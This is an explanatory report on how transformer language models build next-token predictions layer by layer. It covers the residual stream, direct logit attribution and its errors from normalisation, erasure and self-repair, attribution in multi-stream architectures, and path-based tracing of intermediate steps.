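# How transformer language models build a next-token prediction layer by layer, and what their intermediate outputs show

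## How a transformer produces its next-token prediction

A large language model takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token. Almost all such models are transformers, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls the standard architecture for building them. A transformer passes vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers, through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a result from the vectors it receives and adds it to them. The model turns a vector into a prediction only after the last layer.

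Because each layer adds its output to a running total, a researcher can inspect the total after any layer or isolate what one layer contributed. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) rewrote the usual transformer equations to make these additions easier to see. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out how trained networks compute their outputs, take much of their picture of the transformer from this paper. Like this report, the paper covers decoder-only transformers, which process text from left to right and have no separate network for encoding an input.

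### One prompt, layer by layer

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" to show non-experts the inside of a language model. A competent model continues the prompt with "Rome".

Before any layer runs, a tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's tokeniser splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model then looks up a vector for each token in a table called the embedding matrix. Each token position now has its own running vector, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it.

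At the last position, this vector initially encodes little more than the word "of" and holds no information about the Colosseum. Elhage and colleagues point out that a model that predicted the next token from this vector alone could at best learn which tokens tend to follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

Attention supplies it. Each layer has an attention part, made of many attention heads running in parallel, and each head moves information between positions. For position i, a head assigns a weight A_ij to every position j, and its output is

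W_O · Σ_j A_ij · W_V · x_j

where x_j is the normalised vector at position j and W_V and W_O are matrices fixed in training. The weights come from comparing a query vector computed at position i with a key vector computed at each position j, and they sum to one. Causal masking sets the weight of every later position to zero, so a position can receive information only from itself and from earlier text. The outputs of the heads simply add up. In the example, attention is the only route by which anything about "Colosseum" can reach the position of "of".

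The other part of a layer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on one position at a time. It uses a matrix multiplication to expand the vector, typically to four times its size, applies a nonlinear function to each value, and uses another multiplication to return the result to the original size. In the prompt, MLPs at the last piece of "Colosseum" may turn the name into facts about the building, and a later attention head may then carry the city over to "of". Many large models now split the MLP into "experts" and run only a few of them per token, but they still add the result to the residual stream.

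Write h_l for the state at some position after layer l, and u_l for everything that layer l added there, attention and MLP together. Then

h_l = h_(l−1) + u_l

Papers that number each update by the state it starts from, such as *Dual Attention Residuals* (2026), give the same rule in the form h_(l+1) = h_l + u_l. With h_0 for the embedding and L for the number of layers, the rule unrolls to

h_L = h_0 + u_1 + u_2 + … + u_L

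This sum is exact, but its later terms depend on the earlier ones. Layer 30 computes u_30 from states that contain the first 29 updates, so changing an early update usually changes the later ones too.

### From the last state to a probability

To turn h_L into a choice among tokens, the model first normalises the vector. A common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. Most current models also normalise the copy of the state that each attention or MLP part takes as input, but not the residual stream itself. The stream therefore tends to grow in magnitude with depth, as *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes, and any single layer's share of it shrinks. The final normalisation removes the effect of this magnitude, so doubling h_L would not change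 the prediction.

Next comes the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row per vocabulary token. The score of a token, its logit, is the dot product of its row with the normalised state. Each row thus picks out a direction in the vector space, meaning a vector considered without regard to its length, and a state that points further along the direction for "Rome" gives "Rome" a higher logit. Softmax then converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

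p = softmax(W_U · norm(h_L))

Suppose the vocabulary held only "Rome", "Naples" and "Verona", with logits of 12, 9 and 8. Softmax would give them probabilities of about 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. Adding the same number to all three logits would leave these probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between the logits.

The model performs this last step at every position, so while it predicts what follows "of", it also predicts what follows "The" and "is". Lincroft and colleagues found that this confused newcomers, because a chat window shows only the finished reply. To write more than one token, the system picks a token from the distribution at the last position, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

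### State and update

People use "the output of layer 20" to mean either the state vector h_20, which is the running total after twenty layers, or the update vector u_20, which is what layer 20 added to that total.

A layer's update and the state it produces can point in opposite directions. If the state before layer 20 scores 7 along the direction for "Rome" and the layer's update, u_20, contributes −1, the resulting state, h_20, still scores 6. The "Rome" component visible in h_20 therefore came from earlier in the network, perhaps from layer 3, and layer 20 reduced it. A late state can also lack something that an early update contained. Elhage and colleagues describe information as staying in the stream until some layer removes it, and they saw hints that certain neurons and heads remove information by adding the negative of what is already there.

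The difference between states and updates matters just as much when a researcher changes the model instead of inspecting it. Deleting u_20 removes one layer's contribution, while replacing h_20 overwrites everything accumulated at that position since the embedding. Of the methods for turning vectors back into tokens, the lenses work on states and direct logit attribution works on updates.

### How large these vectors are, and which models change the sum

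IBM's Granite 4.1 30B, from April 2026, is a fairly plain current example. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists it with 64 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The table compares it with two models from the *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) report and two smaller Japanese-language derivatives of open models, whose sizes come from *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (2026).

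| Model | Layers | Width of the state | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 30B | 64 | 4,096 | 100,352 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61 | 7,168 | about 128,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43 | 4,096 | about 128,000 |
| Llama-3.1-Swallow 8B | 32 | 4,096 | 128,256 |
| GPT-OSS-Swallow 20B | 24 | 2,880 | 201,088 |

Granite's unembedding matrix therefore has about 411 million entries. The vocabulary has about 25 times as many tokens as the state has dimensions, so the directions for different tokens cannot all be linearly independent. Changing a state to raise one token's logit will generally change the logits of other tokens too.

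Some of the newest open models no longer follow the plain recurrence. DeepSeek-V4 keeps four residual streams side by side. If X_l stands for all four together and F_l for a layer's computation, its rule is

X_(l+1) = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l)

where A_l forms the layer's input from the four streams, C_l distributes its output among them, and B_l mixes the streams with one another. Unrolled, this is still a sum with one term per layer, but each term now passes through all the later mixing matrices, and the model computes those afresh for every input. Attention Residuals, the scheme in Moonshot's 93-layer Kimi K3, goes further. In its full form, as *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) explains, each attention or MLP part receives a learned weighted mixture of the embedding and all earlier outputs, where the standard stream gives every output the same weight. Other models repeat layers. Raschka's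 entry for GLM-5.4 has layers 27 to 54 running twice, which makes 106 layer applications from 78 distinct layers, and "the state after layer 30" then names two vectors. Findings from models with the plain sum may hold for these designs, but somebody has to check.

### What training scores

Training compares the model's predictions with real text. If x_(t+1) is the token that actually followed position t, the next-token loss at that position is

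loss_t = −log p_t(x_(t+1)), with p_t = softmax(W_U · norm(h_(L,t)))

where h_(L,t) is the final state at position t. The training procedure averages this over positions and texts and adjusts the weights to lower the average. In the three-city illustration, the loss is about 0.07 if the next token is "Rome" and about 3.07 if it is "Naples". (With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.) Thanks to causal masking, one pass over a text yields a scored prediction at every position that has a successor: the distribution after "The" against the first piece of "Colosseum", and so on up to the distribution after "of" against "Rome".

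Only final states appear in that formula. Training changes every layer, because every layer affects some final state, but the loss sets no target for h_20 or any other state before the last. It does not penalise an intermediate state for giving a poor prediction when unembedded early, so it does not determine much of what that state contains. DeepSeek-V4 adds a second objective, in which an extra module after the last layer predicts one token further ahead. This objective has a weight of 0.3 for most of training and 0.1 near the end, and it sets no target for the intermediate states either.

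Researchers studying intermediate states often use two related quantities, perplexity and KL divergence. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so an average loss of 2 nats corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.4, the same as guessing evenly among about seven tokens. KL divergence measures how far a distribution q is from a reference distribution p. It is the average under p of log(p/q), and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Researchers use it to compare the prediction extracted from an intermediate state with the model's final prediction.

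### What a state contains and what the model uses

Even if someone can recover "Rome" from the state at "Colosseum" after layer 20, the model's answer may not depend on what they recovered.

Researchers usually recover information from a model's states with a probe, a small and typically linear classifier trained to predict some property from those states. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that a probe measures whether information is available, not whether it has any causal role. A high score does not by itself establish availability, because a probe can score well by memorising which word goes with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that control tasks guard against this by assigning random labels to words. If a probe learns the random labels about as well as the real ones, its score shows little about the model.

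A probe can also find information that the model's own unembedding misses. The difference between two answers' logits depends on the model's state only along one direction, the difference between their rows of W_U, while a probe can use any direction. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) followed Pythia-6.9B through pretraining and found that its states encoded whether a subject was singular or plural along a direction that the model's own readout did not yet use.

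Finding out what the model uses requires changing something inside it and observing the output. Ablation removes a component or direction from the running model. Patching replaces part of the state with a value from another run or one the researcher chose. In a simple case of patching, Lincroft and colleagues run a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, take the state at "Tower" after layer 20, and put it into the Colosseum prompt at the same layer. The model then answers "Paris". *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) scores such results by dividing the rise in the target answer's probability by the gap in that probability between the two unpatched runs. A value near 1 means that the patched part was enough to transfer the answer.

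The Jacobian is a shortcut for predicting the effect of a very small change. It is the matrix of rates at which each coordinate of an output changes as each coordinate of an input changes. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses Jacobians that relate an intermediate state to the final states at the same position and later ones. Replacing a large part of the intermediate state may have a different effect from the one these Jacobians predict.

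A toy setting shows most clearly how much the information a probe can recover from a model can differ from what the model uses. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers on nested brackets, where each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. Probes could recover the nesting depth from the residual stream. On the harder versions of the task, the probe's estimates correlated with true depth at 0.67, yet ablating the depth directions did not reduce accuracy. Blocking only the attention link from a closing bracket to its matching opener reduced accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a randomly chosen link.

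The model may still use the depth information, since further interventions on queries and keys indicated that the decodable directions help set the attention pattern. The ablation shows only that the model can do without these directions in the residual stream, perhaps because enough of the information survives elsewhere. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that using tiny models on a task that depends on retrieving one token could favour a sharp result.

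Full-size models show a similar but less clear pattern. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether models encode the larger category a thing belongs to, and whether changing the directions found for that relation changes the predicted word. In Qwen3 14B, the relation was often reasonably easy to decode, but changing its directions had only a weak effect on the prediction. Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B scored relatively high on both tests, so how well the decoded information reflects what a model uses to make its prediction has to be tested for each model.

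## Splitting the final score among layers, attention heads and neurons

Apart from the normalisation, each logit is a dot product with the final state h_L, which is the sum of the embedding and all the updates. The logit for "Rome" therefore splits into one number for each term in that sum, and researchers can compare these numbers to see which layers produced the answer. They call this direct logit attribution.

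The normalisation needs some care. Write ρ for the root mean square of h_L, by which RMSNorm divides. RMSNorm's learned constants are the same for every input, so one can fold them into W_U beforehand. If w_y is token y's row after that step, then

logit_y = (w_y · h_0 + w_y · u_1 + … + w_y · u_L) / ρ

The value of ρ depends on the whole final state, so it can't be attributed to any single update. Researchers run the model once, record ρ and treat it as a constant. Each update then has its own term, w_y · u_l / ρ, and the terms add up to the logit the model computed. The word "direct" means that a term counts only what the update itself adds to the final state. Its effects through later layers are counted in those layers' terms.

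### Why researchers compare two tokens

A single logit is hard to interpret. Softmax depends only on differences, so an update that raised every token's logit by 5 would have a large term for "Rome" without making "Rome" any more likely. Researchers therefore usually pick two candidate tokens, a and b, and split the difference between their logits, using w_a − w_b in place of w_y. This difference has a plain meaning, because the softmax denominator is the same for both tokens and cancels:

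logit_a − logit_b = log(p_a / p_b)

In an invented model, states have two coordinates and the vocabulary holds only "Paris" and "London". The rows of W_U are (1, 1) for Paris and (0, 2) for London. The model has one layer, so three vectors make up the final state.

| Part | Vector | Paris | London | Paris minus London |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention update | (0, 2) | 2 | 4 | −2 |
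| MLP update | (3, −1) | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| Final state | (4, 1) | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The root mean square of (4, 1) is √(17/2), or 2.915. The logit difference is therefore 3 / 2.915 = 1.03, which gives "Paris" a probability of about 74%. The attention update shifts the prediction towards "London", because it adds 4 to London's score and only 2 to Paris's. The Paris column alone would not show this. The model predicts "Paris" only because of the MLP.

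The choice of the two tokens also affects what the analysis can find. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) discusses a well-known earlier analysis of sentences in which John and Mary go to a store and John buys flowers for someone. That analysis split the difference between the logits for "Mary" and "John" among the model's components. This isolates what favors one name over the other, but it leaves out what makes a name likely at all, because contributions that raise both logits equally cancel. *Summing Up The Facts* instead subtracts the average logit over the whole vocabulary, which keeps those contributions.

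### Heads, source tokens and neurons

A layer's update is itself a sum, so we can split the score further. The attention part adds up the outputs of its heads, so each head gets its own term. Qwen3-4B has 36 layers with 32 heads each, which makes 1,152 head terms and 36 MLP terms for every prediction.

A head's output is in turn a weighted sum over earlier positions. The part of head output at position i that came from position j has the term

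A_ij · (w_y · W_O W_V x_j) / ρ

where A_ij is the attention weight and x_j the normalised vector at position j. One can add these terms up over any stretch of the prompt. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, do this for prompts in which a system instruction and a user's request conflict, such as one asking for English and the other for French. For each head, they compare how much the two stretches of text contribute to the first token of the reply. Where the user's text contributes more, they scale up the head's value vectors (the W_V x_j above) at the system instruction and scale down those at the user's text. In one set of tests, Llama-3.1-8B went from following the system instruction 6.8% of the time to 83.5%, and in another Llama-3.1-70B went from 4.9% to 92.0%.

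So the terms were good enough to find heads worth editing. This doesn't show that each term is accurate, because the edits also change the input to all later layers.

Chughtai and colleagues introduced the split by source token to study how models recall facts. Their prompts have the form "The Colosseum is in the country of", and their main model was Pythia-2.8B. They found several kinds of contribution at the last position:

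- Some heads draw almost entirely on the subject, "Colosseum", and raise facts about it, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
- Others draw on the words "country of" and raise many countries, with little regard to the subject.
- Mixed heads do both, and the split by source token separates their two contributions.
- MLPs also raise many countries.

"Italy" is the token whose score all of these contributions raise. Most of them would not produce the right answer alone, but their sum does. The heads that draw on the subject add facts about it even when those facts are irrelevant to the question. For example, when a prompt is about which country Michael Jordan is from, at least one head still raises the score of "basketball".

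This additive account has held up as a description of how models often work, but the source-token split becomes less reliable as prompts get longer. By the middle layers, the vector at "country" may already contain information that earlier heads moved there from "Colosseum", so the term for "country" partly measures the effect of "Colosseum". Chughtai and colleagues saw signs of this in their mixed heads, and their preliminary results suggest that in larger models the heads that attend to "country of" depend more on the subject.

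An MLP's contribution to the score can be split among its neurons. The MLP's last step multiplies the vector of neuron activations by a matrix, so its output is the sum of each neuron's activation a_k times a fixed vector v_k. Each neuron therefore contributes a_k (w_y · v_k) / ρ to the score. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* by Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) made this view common. They multiplied the fixed vectors by the unembedding matrix and found that the highest-scoring tokens for a vector often shared a recognisable theme. They argue that MLPs build a prediction mostly by promoting candidate tokens, and less by ruling tokens out.

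This kind of analysis worked well on a small model. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on Sudoku solutions, with one token for each way of placing a digit in a cell. In the last MLP they found 91 neurons that fire when a particular cell has only one possible digit left. Judged by its output weights, such a neuron adds 3.00 on average to the logits of all nine placements in its cell and almost nothing to those in other cells. These neurons make the model fill in that cell next instead of another. Comparing the logits of two digits in the same cell would have missed them. The correct digit nearly always had a higher logit than the other eight before the last MLP ran.

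Kniazev and Fijalkow then ablated the neurons for the cell that the model was about to fill, on boards with two such cells. The correct placement's logit fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, while the logit for the other cell's correct placement rose slightly. This drop in logit is much larger than the 3.00, probably because the 3.00 comes from the output weights alone and a neuron that fires strongly adds several times as much.

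### Accounting for one answer in full

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) gives one of the most complete accounts of this kind for ordinary language models. The prompts list short sentences, each followed by an arrow and a made-up label, such as "foo" for pleasant sentences and "bar" for unpleasant ones. The model has to label a new sentence. With twelve examples in the prompt, Qwen3-4B gives the correct label a log-probability 0.68 nats higher than the wrong one on average, which makes it about twice as likely. When the other label becomes the correct one, the original label's advantage falls by 1.33 nats.

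| Components | Share of the preference (nats) | Share of the swing (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, layers 30–35 | +0.66 | −1.12 |
| Attention, layers 21–29 | +0.14 | −0.36 |
| Late MLPs | −0.11 | +0.25 |
| Everything else, by subtraction | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Total | +0.68 | −1.33 |

The parts that Gao and Gao recorded add up to the model's preference with a mean error of 0.045 nats. The error would be zero in exact arithmetic, so it presumably comes from rounding, since they ran the models in 16-bit precision.

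Nearly all of the preference comes from attention in the last six layers, but no single head there is responsible for it. In Qwen, 14 heads account for half of the swing and 46 account for 80%. Those 46 are only 4% of Qwen's heads, but that is still a lot for choosing between two labels. In SmolLM3-3B, which was also tested, the corresponding counts are 8 and 45.

Gao and Gao attribute this to how little one head can add. A head's contribution is at most its attention to the labels, times the size of the difference between the vectors it outputs for the two labels, times the length of w_a − w_b, divided by ρ. No head in Qwen directly added more than 0.2 nats, so a preference of 1.3 nats would need at least seven heads. Changing the preference by 1.3 nats would need at least four, because each head can go from +0.2 to −0.2.

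The table does not show where the information came from. The heads in layers 21–29 look up the matching labels, but their direct terms are small because much of the information they retrieve reaches the final score through later heads and MLPs.

### The scale depends on every update

Holding ρ fixed makes the terms add up, but it also means that a term may differ from how much the logit would change if the update were removed from the final state.

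The Paris and London model shows the gap. The MLP's term is 4 / 2.915, or 1.37. Without the MLP update the final state would be (1, 2), with a root mean square of 1.58 and a logit difference of −0.63. Taking the MLP away therefore changes the difference by 1.66. For the embedding the error goes the other way: its term is 0.34, but removing it costs only 0.13. (For the attention update the two numbers agree, but only because (4, −1) happens to have the same root mean square as (4, 1).)

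In general, if ρ' is the root mean square without update u, the true direct effect exceeds the term by

w · (h_L − u) · (1/ρ − 1/ρ')

The error thus depends on the combined score of everything else in the final state. When that score is large, even a tiny change of scale has a large effect.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this error for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small. They compared each head's term for the correct next token with the change in that token's logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final state. On average the two differed by 49% of the size of the true effect (confidence interval 30% to 66%), a large error for a method that researchers often describe as exact. The error may be smaller for logit differences, because the measurement used single logits, and any score that all tokens share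 enters the formula above for a single logit but cancels in a difference.

The same researchers also built versions of GPT-2 that avoid this error. One normalisation step at a time, they replaced the division by each vector's own scale with division by a fixed average, and they fine-tuned the model after each replacement. The scale in the resulting models is constant, so the attribution is exact, but it describes a slightly different model from the original GPT-2. For GPT-2 XL, the largest version, the loss on web text rose by about 0.03 nats. On a broader collection of text, that model's average loss rose from 2.4 to 130 because it was extremely overconfident on a very small number of samples.

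Some components change the model's confidence only through the scale. Suppose the invented model had one more neuron, which added (2, 2) to the final state. This raises the scores of "Paris" and "London" by 4 each, so the neuron's term in the difference is zero. But it also increases the root mean square from 2.92 to 4.74, which shrinks the difference from 1.03 to 0.63 and lowers the probability of "Paris" from 74% to 65%.

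Real models contain neurons like this. Baroni and colleagues examined three of these "confidence neurons" in the last MLP of GPT-2 Medium, each with large output weights and a nearly uniform effect on all logits. Replacing a neuron's activation with its average raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the version without normalisation. Fine-tuning alone weakened the neurons in a comparison model, so removing normalisation may not explain the whole change. It does explain why the effect disappeared completely, since a neuron that acts only through the scale has no effect once the scale is fixed. The models without normalisation were also generally more confident.

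### When later layers erase what earlier ones wrote

In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found a clear case of the erasure that Elhage and colleagues had seen hints of. They found it in a four-layer model and showed how it can make direct logit attribution misleading.

Janiak and colleagues tracked the output of one head in the first layer. For a state a and a head output b, the quantity (a · b) / |b|² measures how much of b is present in a. It is 1 if all of b is there and 0 if none is. The head's output stayed in the residual stream almost unchanged through the first two layers. Then six of the eight heads in the third layer wrote in the opposite direction and removed about 91% of it. To check that these six heads were responding to the first-layer head, the researchers subtracted that head's output from their input. This prevented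 most of the erasure. After the third layer's attention, 91% of the output was still in the stream, compared with 12% in a normal run.

The early head and the heads that erase its output have separate terms that largely cancel. Across sample texts, the erasing heads removed about 61% of the early head's apparent contribution to the difference between the top two tokens' scores. The early head's term alone therefore makes the head look far more important than it was.

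Janiak and colleagues then wrote prompts to exploit this. In one, something is in the cupboard, "either on the top or on the", and the model predicts "bottom". The early head has a sizeable term in favour of "bottom" over "top", but the term hardly changed when they fed the head unrelated text instead. The term therefore doesn't show how the model completes the phrase, because the head adds something that happens to resemble "bottom" whatever the prompt is about. The same swap drastically changed the terms of the other heads with large terms, as expected of heads that respond to the prompt.

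The sum is still correct, and each term accurately records what a head wrote, but it is a mistake to read one term as that head's influence on the answer. Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers, so that a constant contribution cancels out, and checking the result with patching. They studied one head in one small model and picked prompts to make the effect visible, so it is unclear how often erasure misleads in practice.

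### When the model makes up for a missing part

Researchers can check an attribution by ablating the component and measuring how far the logit falls, but it often falls by less than the attribution predicts. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues ablated attention layers in a language model and found that a later layer partly compensated by contributing more to the answer. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, can lead a network to develop backups, but it can't explain this result because they trained the model without it.

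*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found similar compensation after ablating single heads in several model families, on ordinary text. The compensation was incomplete and erratic, with later layers restoring little on some prompts and overshooting on others.

Rushing and Nanda describe two mechanisms behind this self-repair, neither of which requires the model to detect damage. First, removing an update usually makes the final state smaller, so normalisation, which divides the state by its root mean square, enlarges every remaining contribution. In the Paris and London model, removing the embedding takes away a term of 0.34, and the change of scale restores 0.21 of it. Second, if later components cancel part of what a head writes, ablating the head leaves them with nothing to cancel. They then stop lowering the answer's score, which can be mistaken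 for active compensation. This happens in the four-layer model, where the third-layer heads mostly stop erasing once they cannot read the early head's output.

A component can therefore have a large term and a small ablation effect. The term measures the component's contribution in the original run, while ablation creates a different run in which later layers receive different inputs. The term is the number to use when explaining how the model produced its answer, and the ablation effect helps show whether the model could have managed without the component.

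Gao and Gao may have observed self-repair. They predicted from their attribution that knocking out the seven heads with the largest direct effects in the last six layers would remove 0.3 to 0.5 nats of the 0.68, but it removed 0.16. The confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.56 to a gain of 0.24, so the prediction might still be right, and they count the result as weak support. Either self-repair or noise could explain the shortfall.

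The last MLP avoids most of these problems because no later layer can compensate. This makes the Sudoku neurons an unusually simple case, because their output passes through only the final normalisation before the logits are computed.

### Models with several residual streams

Everything so far assumes one residual stream. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability methods make the same assumption and do not carry over directly to models with several streams. Direct logit attribution carries over fairly well, but it needs one extra number per update.

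These models follow the rule that DeepSeek-V4 uses, X_(l+1) = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l), under the name of hyper-connections. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, write out the unrolled sum. Suppose that the model forms its final vector as a weighted sum of the streams, with weights r. Then the layer's contribution to that vector is F_l multiplied by

c_l = r · B_(L−1) … B_(l+1) · C_l

The factor c_l is a single number because the matrices mix streams but not the coordinates within a stream. The layer's term becomes c_l (w_y · F_l) / ρ. Because the matrices vary with the input, c_l has to come from the same run, as ρ does.

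With unrestricted mixing matrices, c_l could take almost any value. Xie and colleagues found that in a model with 27 billion parameters, the product of the matrices could amplify a signal by a factor of up to 3,000, which also made training unstable. To prevent this, they required each mixing matrix to have no negative entries and to have rows and columns that sum to one. *DeepSeek-V4* adopted the same constraint.

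This restriction happens to be good news for attribution. Li, Sha and Yang (2026), in *The Birkhoff Geometry of Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, prove that under it, the average of the streams follows the ordinary residual rule, with each update multiplied by a factor between 0 and 2. If a model simply averaged its streams before unembedding, c_l would be that factor, and one could ignore the mixing matrices altogether. (Real models satisfy the condition on the columns only approximately, so the result would be slightly off.)

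Splitting the score would take more work in a model that weighted its streams unequally at the end, because differences between the streams would then affect the score too. Li and colleagues show that mixing shrinks these differences. Thirty layers of mixing spread an early update almost evenly across four streams if every entry of every mixing matrix is at least 0.02.

Measurements of DeepSeek-V4-Flash in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggest that mixing takes place mainly in the first 22 of its 43 layers. After that, the matrices are close to the identity, so each stream continues more or less by itself. Replacing the later matrices with exact identities raised perplexity by only 1.9%, while replacing the early ones raised it by 41%. A typical attention or MLP part also puts most of its output into about two of the four streams. A late update therefore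 stays roughly where the layer put it, and its c_l depends heavily on how the model reads the streams at the end.

Replacing each of the early matrices with its average raised perplexity by only 0.2%, so their variation between tokens matters little for performance. An analyst might therefore be able to use one set of average mixing matrices for the whole model, though nobody seems to have tested whether this would change the attributions. Tencent's Hy4-preview, which Zhao and colleagues mention as a newer design, keeps four streams but fixes the mixing matrices at the identity, so their product is also the identity and c_l is r · C_l.

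Attention Residuals, the scheme in Kimi K3 that feeds each part of the network a weighted mixture of earlier outputs, changes the sum in another way. The model computes the weights for each token with a softmax over depth. If the unembedding also reads such a mixture, each update's term must be multiplied by its weight. These weights depend on the outputs, so an analyst has to hold them fixed too, and removing one update would also change the other terms through the weights. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a less resource-intensive variant that adds up outputs as usual within blocks of four transformer layers and applies the weights only to whole blocks. Updates in the same completed block then share a weight, so an analyst can still compare their relative sizes directly.

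## Tracing how one intermediate step feeds the next

Direct logit attribution leaves out an update's effects through later layers, so an early update can have a direct term of zero and still determine the answer. Suppose layer 3's update is perpendicular to the difference between the directions for "Rome" and "Paris", which makes its direct term zero. If a head in layer 20 turns that update into a vector that scores 4 along the difference, the attribution assigns all 4 to layer 20. Layer 3's effect through layer 20 is called an indirect effect. Gao and Gao's label-matching heads work largely through such effects.

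### Expanding a small model into paths

Elhage and colleagues worked out the indirect effects exactly for a model with two attention layers, no MLPs and no normalisation. They run the model once, record every attention weight, and from then on treat the weights as constants. With its weights frozen, an attention layer is a linear map from the states at all positions to the updates at all positions. Call the two maps H_1 and H_2, and write W_E for the embedding matrix and t for the tokens of the prompt. The logits are

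W_U (I + H_2)(I + H_1) W_E t

where the identity I stands for the residual stream carrying a vector forward unchanged. Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, one for each kind of route from the prompt to the logits:

- W_U W_E t skips both layers, so it can only predict from the current token.
- W_U H_1 W_E t passes through a first-layer head.
- W_U H_2 W_E t passes through a second-layer head.
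- W_U H_2 H_1 W_E t passes through a first-layer head and then a second-layer head.

Direct logit attribution counts the sum of the last two terms as the second layer's contribution. The path expansion splits that contribution into the part that comes from the embeddings and the part that comes from the first layer's output.

Each attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, so the terms split further. Two layers with 12 heads each give 1 + 12 + 12 + 144 = 169 paths. In general, L layers of n heads give (1 + n)^L paths. Qwen3-4B has 36 layers of 32 heads, which gives about 5 × 10^54 paths, not counting those through MLPs.

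Researchers can measure these paths in groups, since there are too many to list. Elhage and colleagues rerun the model with its recorded attention weights and replace every head's output with zero, so that only the direct path remains. They also save what each head would have written. In the next run they insert the saved outputs, which adds every path through exactly one head. Each further run adds paths that pass through one more head. The change in loss between runs measures how much the added paths contribute. In their two-layer model, the paths through two heads mattered little.

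The first layer was still essential, because it influenced where the second layer attended. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again. A first-layer head has already recorded at each position which token came just before it. At the second "Aunt", a second-layer head attends to "Sally", because the token before it was "Aunt", and copies it. Elhage and colleagues call such heads induction heads. The four terms above omit this interaction because it changes the attention weights in H_2, which the method holds fixed. Capturing it requires a separate expansion of the attention scores, in which (I + H_1) appears once on the query side and once on the key side.

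### Freezing the whole model

The expansion cannot continue through MLPs, because their nonlinear functions do not multiply out. One response is to freeze these functions as well. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) uses the fact that every operation in many open models has the form A(x)·x, an input-dependent matrix times the input. For example, the activation function Swish multiplies x by sigmoid(x). At x = 2, the sigmoid is 0.881 and the output is 1.76. If we hold 0.881 fixed, the function becomes multiplication by 0.881, which is linear and still gives 1.76 at x = 2.

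Golden does this for every activation function, attention pattern and normalisation in the model. The final vector y is then

y = M_1 x_1 + M_2 x_2 + … + M_k x_k

with one matrix M_i for each token embedding x_i in the prompt. On models up to Qwen 3 14B, this sum reproduces the model's own output with a relative error below 10^−13, which is about as close as double-precision arithmetic allows. The ordinary Jacobian fails the same test. In the Swish example the true slope at x = 2 is 1.09, and multiplying that by 2 gives 2.18 instead of 1.76.

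An exact match of this kind doesn't explain much by itself, because for any nonzero input and any output, some matrix maps one to the other. Golden's matrices are more interesting than an arbitrary one, since they come from the model's own weights, but they treat as constants which positions the model attended to and which neurons were active for that input. For example, multiplying by 0.881 matches Swish at x = 2, but at x = −2 it gives −1.76, where Swish gives −0.24. Golden likewise points out that the matrices are accurate only at the input that produced them, not at nearby inputs, and must be recomputed for every prompt.

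The matrices can still summarize a single prediction. When Llama 3.2 3B continues "The bridge out of Marin is the" with "most", a few directions account for most of each matrix. Golden converted these directions to tokens and found "most" and "first" on the output side. The input side included "bridge" and "Marin", along with some tokens with no clear connection to the prompt.

### Building an attribution graph

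To see intermediate steps, we need parts that a person can name, and individual neurons rarely qualify because most respond to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore train a substitute for the MLPs. It has many more units, called features, and only a few are active at a time. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as the word "digital" or a request for the name of a sport.

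Their substitute is a cross-layer transcoder. If x_l is the residual stream at layer l, the activations of that layer's features are

a_l = JumpReLU(E_l x_l)

where E_l is a trained matrix and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Each feature can write to its own layer and to all later ones, so the reconstructed MLP output at layer l is

m_l = D_(1→l) a_1 + D_(2→l) a_2 + … + D_(l→l) a_l

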